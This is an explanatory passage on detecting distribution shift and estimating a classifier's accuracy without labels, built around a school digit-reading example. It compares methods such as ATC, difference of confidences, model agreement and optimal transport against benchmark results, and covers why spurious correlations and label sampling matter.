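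Both papers also identify cases where detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues include cases where the images' classes and styles clearly differ from the familiar ones, which fits the good benchmark results on very different classes. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. Their procedure then amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take an enormous number of examples if it has dozens of dimensions and τ is small.

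## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled deployment data

An OOD detector scores inputs one at a time, but a school that has scanned a month's forms can examine thousands of digits together. The school wants to know what share of these digits the network reads correctly. It has the trained network and the developers' labelled test images, but no labels for its own digits.

### Testing whether a batch differs

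The school can first test whether its digits come from the same distribution as the developers' images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests. The best one overall used the classifier's own outputs:

1. Run the classifier on old and new images and record the softmax probabilities, which are ten numbers per digit.
2. For each of the ten numbers, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old digits and 48% of the new ones have a probability below 0.02 for the class "7", the gap at that point is 18 percentage points.
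3. Turn each gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from one distribution. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
4. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing by the number of tests keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

This test detected 47% of simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. The shifts included added noise, rotated images and missing images of the digit zero. With 100 images, the test detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. A second classifier, trained to tell old images from new ones, detected 21% of shifts from 100 images and 67% from 10,000.

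A detected shift may be harmless. The tests found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, apparently because the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They also found a difference in COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, when the old images covered one half of the angles and the new images the other. Neither difference hurt the classifier. With a large enough batch, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A test that uses only the inputs also can't detect a concept shift, in which only the correct labels change.

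Measuring how far the new data differ from the old doesn't reliably predict accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) used synthetic corruptions to learn how accuracy falls as this distance grows. Predictions based on one common measure, the Fréchet distance, were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points on other corruptions. On natural shifts, such as sketches and newly collected photographs, they were worse than using the network's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, which was off by 9.2 points.

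*Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether accuracy on the deployment data has fallen by more than a margin the user sets, rather than whether those data differ from the test data. Without labels, that accuracy has to be estimated.

### Average thresholded confidence

If a network is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. But networks are often overconfident, especially on shifted data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, uses labelled old data to correct for this. Here are ten invented predictions on old digits and ten on new ones, each sorted by confidence:

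| Old digits, confidence | Right? | New digits, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 99% |
| 98% | Yes | 97% |
| 97% | Yes | 95% |
| 96% | Yes | 90% |
| 94% | No | 86% |
| 92% | Yes | 83% |
| 88% | Yes | 68% |
| 81% | Yes | 66% |
| 70% | No | 58% |
| 55% | Yes | 48% |

1. Count the errors on the old digits. There are two in ten.
2. Choose a threshold that puts the same number of old digits below it. Anything between 70% and 81% works, so take 75%.
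3. Count the new digits below the threshold. There are four.
4. Take their share as the error rate. The estimated accuracy on the new digits is 60%.

The threshold doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, since the network classifies one old digit below it correctly and one above it incorrectly. The accuracy estimate is right as long as these two kinds of exception are equal in number, and the method relies on this also being true of the new data.

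Garg and colleagues got the best results with a score that uses all the softmax probabilities instead of only the largest. For one network design, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on natural shifts of ImageNet. They were off by 7 to 18 points when the new images showed subgroups missing from training, as when a network has learned "dog" from retrievers and then has to label huskies.

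### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues' own method subtracts the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy:

new accuracy ≈ old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence).

In the table, average confidence falls from 87% to 79%, so the estimate is the test accuracy of 80% minus 8 points, or 72%. This assumes that the network is overconfident by the same seven points on both sets. The same ten new predictions give estimates of 79% from average confidence, 72% from the difference and 60% from ATC, and we can't tell from the predictions which is closest.

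Across 12 ImageNet networks and six natural shifts, accuracy estimates from the difference of confidences were off by 7.2 points on average. Adjusting the method using synthetic corruptions reduced the average error to 5.0 points, whereas assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave an error of 23 points. The adjusted method failed on ImageNet-A, where it was off by 39 points. The makers of ImageNet-A chose its photographs because a classifier got them wrong.

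### Agreement between models

Comparing the answers of two networks is another way to estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose that for some kind of blurred digit, 80% of separately trained copies of a network answer 7 and 20% answer 1, and that 80% of these digits really are 7s and the rest are 1s. A random copy is then wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and two random copies also disagree 32% of the time. The disagreement rate therefore gives the error rate, provided that the copies' answers split in the same proportions as the true labels.

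Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to avoid that condition. For many shifts, a network's new accuracy lies on a straight line against its old accuracy, on the probit scale. They found that agreement between pairs of networks then lies on nearly the same line. On the satellite images in FMoW, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. A developer can fit the line to agreement, which needs no new labels, and then apply it to accuracy:

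Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line.

The method assumes that the two lines coincide, a pattern that has been observed in neural networks but not proved. A developer can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the agreement points form a line. They did for eight of the ten datasets on which Baek and colleagues tested the method, and on seven of those eight, their best version was off by about two percentage points or less. For the other two datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the agreement points were scattered and the estimates were off by about five percentage points. The developer needs at least three networks, but these can be saved versions from a single training run.

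### Confidence optimal transport

If half the digits in a two-class problem used to be 7s and the network now answers 7 for 80% of them, either the pupils are writing more 7s or the network is making mistakes. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, assume the latter. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), gives each new image a label so that the labels have the same proportions as in the old data. Of all the ways to do this, it picks the one that minimises

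(1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢₖ|,

where pₖ(xᵢ) is the network's probability for class k, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the label given to image i and 0 for the other classes. The minimum is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the network classifies eight digits as 7s and two as 1s, always with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. COT has to label five digits as 7s and five as 1s, so it changes three of the network's 7s to 1s. Those three digits each have a cost of 0.9 and the other seven each have a cost of 0.1, which gives an estimated error rate of 34%. A variant, COTT, counts the images whose cost exceeds a threshold, much as ATC does. With a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, its estimate is 30%.

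If the batch really contains eight 7s and two 1s, the network could be right every time, which would make both estimates far too pessimistic. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) studied a radar application where the training proportions were a good guide. Average confidence became less accurate as the predicted proportions drifted, while most of the transport-based estimates stayed within ten points of the true error rate.

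Lu and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points. Nonliving-26 is a set of ImageNet objects with subgroups missing from training, and CivilComments is a collection of online comments.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two copies | ATC | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
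| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 31.4 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 9.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

COTT did best on the first three rows but was worse than plain average confidence on CivilComments, where the class proportions change.

A more recent tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence separately for each class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can get the overall accuracy right and still be wrong for every class. MOVAL also combines several confidence scores and can estimate measures such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the network detects.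 Over 6,572 test settings, it cut estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods. The shifts were mainly changes in how the images were taken, such as a different scanner, which are less likely to change the correct label.

### Why no method can work for every shift

Suppose 100 of the school's 1,000 digits are a vertical stroke with a long slanting stroke at the top. The network labels all of them 7s and classifies 880 of the other 900 digits correctly. People in some places write a 7 this way, but elsewhere people write a 1 this way and put a crossbar on their 7s.

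| What the pupils meant | Slanting-stroke digits right | Other digits right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 of 100 | 880 of 900 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 of 100 | 880 of 900 | 88% |

The images, the network and its confidence are identical in both rows. A method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both schools, so it will be off by at least five points at one of them. If the true labels could be anything, the network's accuracy on the same batch could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

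Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, knowing the old distribution of images and labels and the new distribution of images is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. This also requires assumptions that determine p(y|x), the relationship between input and label in the new data, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out for a related problem that more unlabelled inputs give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't reveal which labelling is correct. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes the same obstacle in the classical theory, whose error bounds include a term for how well one classifier can fit both old and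 new labels. That term generally can't be estimated without new labels.

Either of two common assumptions is enough to determine accuracy on the new batch without labelling it. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so one can reweight the old labelled images to make each kind as common as in the new batch, provided the old data include every kind in that batch. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes covariate shift as the usual assumption in the field. Under label shift, the appearance of each class stays the same, so one can reweight the old images by class instead.

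But assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can lead to opposite conclusions about the same batch. Suppose half the old digits are 1s and half are 7s, and the network answers 7 for 90% of the 7s and 30% of the 1s. Its accuracy is 80%, and it answers 7 for 60% of all digits. In the new batch, it answers 7 for 78% of them. For simplicity, suppose there are only two kinds of image, one that the network labels 1 and one that it labels 7. Under covariate shift, its 7 answers are still right 75% of the time and its 1 answers 87.5% of the time, so accuracy falls to 78%. Under label shift, 80% of the new digits must be 7s, so accuracy rises to 86%.

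### ODP-Bench

ODP-Bench, published in October 2025, is the broadest test so far of how often the assumptions hold in practice. Yu and colleagues ran ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and true accuracy across the models. They called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

The table gives the correlations for four of the methods. "Agreement" is Baek and colleagues' method.

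| Dataset | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 (replication) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita (new cameras) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
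| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CheXpert (worst group) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Researchers had most often tested methods for estimating accuracy without labels on synthetic corruptions, which are among the easiest shifts. Almost every method works on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, but none reaches 0.7 on either collection of wildlife pictures from new cameras.

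Averages over the ten methods are misleading because one of them, meta-distribution energy, has a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets. On CIFAR-10-C its correlation is −0.83, which lowers the average from 0.92 to 0.75. Reversing the sign of its scores would give a good ranking on CIFAR-10-C but a bad one on CheXpert.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far the estimates are from the true accuracies. A method that put every model's accuracy 20 points too high would still score a perfect 1. A high rank correlation is enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether the chosen one is safe to use. The results for Waterbirds and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, come from only 30 models each, so modest correlations there could be due to chance, though values near −0.8 could not.

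### Why spurious correlations defeat the estimates

Some of the negative values come from the Waterbirds dataset, because COT and COTT assume that the share of waterbirds is the same in the test set as in training. About 23% of the training images show waterbirds, but the test set in ODP-Bench contains only waterbirds on land. A perfect, fully confident network would call every bird in it a waterbird, and COT would estimate that network's error rate at 77%. If an equally confident network called only 23% of the birds waterbirds, COT would estimate its error rate at zero and so rank it above the perfect network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this test may be unfair to the two methods.

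That doesn't explain why confidence and agreement also do badly on CheXpert. To see whether testing on a single class was the problem, Yu and colleagues tested five methods separately on each class of PACS, which has no strong shortcut of this kind. Correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for ATC and from 0.67 to 0.83 for the difference of confidences. This suggests that spurious correlations are the main cause.

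Suppose the classifier that tells circles from squares by colour alone is 99% confident about every picture. In use, 20% of the objects in each class have switched colour, so its accuracy is 80%. Its average confidence is still 99%, so ATC and the difference of confidences both give 100%. Two networks that use the same shortcut agree on every picture, so their agreement also gives 100%. The predicted proportions haven't changed either, so COT gives 99%. Every estimate is about 20 points too high, because a network that uses only colour can't distinguish a switched object from an ordinary member of the other class.

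The estimates can also rank networks in the wrong order. A network that relies more on the shortcut may be more confident and more accurate on the old data, but less accurate on the group where the shortcut misleads.

These methods can still estimate accuracy correctly when a network relies partly on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that uses both a reliable feature and a spurious one, and proved that ATC gives the right accuracy however often the spurious feature points to the wrong class. In their example, the two features conflict whenever this happens, which lowers the classifier's confidence. All the errors and all the predictions below ATC's threshold occur on these inputs, so the error rate and the share of predictions below the threshold rise together. The proof also requires the reliable feature to keep the same range of values within each class. If that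 range shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy. And if a real network gives the reliable feature very little weight, the drop in confidence could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Labelling a sample from deployment

A teacher can replace these assumptions with evidence by labelling some of the school's digits. In the slanting-stroke example, a random sample of 100 digits would include about ten slanting strokes, and the teacher's labels would show whether the pupils meant 1 or 7.

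The binomial formula gives the precision. If the network's accuracy at the school is 79%, the 95% margins are:

| Labelled digits | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,600 | ±2 points |
| 6,400 | ±1 point |

Detecting a large drop in accuracy takes far fewer labels than measuring its size. Suppose the teacher checks 30 random digits and raises an alarm if the network misread three or more. If accuracy were still the developers' 98.6%, the teacher would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time, and if it had fallen to 79%, the teacher would detect the drop about 97% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that they could approximate accuracy on the new data by labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the images.

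Estimating average accuracy requires labelling a random sample of the images. Rabanser and colleagues also tried labelling only the images that looked most unlike the old data, which is a quick way to find out whether a shift is harmful. But accuracy on those images is likely to be lower than the average.

Confidence scores can still make the estimate more precise for the same number of labels. Suppose the network is confident about 80% of the school's digits and reads 95% of these correctly, but reads only 15% of the rest correctly. If the teacher labels 80 confident and 20 unconfident digits, chosen at random within each group, the margin of error for overall accuracy shrinks from 8 points to about 5. A simple random sample would need about 260 labels to match that. If the confidence scores turn out to be worthless, the estimate is still unbiased and about as precise as one from a simple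 random sample of 100 digits.

Like any random test set, a small sample can miss rare groups such as crossed 7s. The estimate also applies only to the period the sample came from, so the school would have to label a new sample when the pupils, forms or scanner change.
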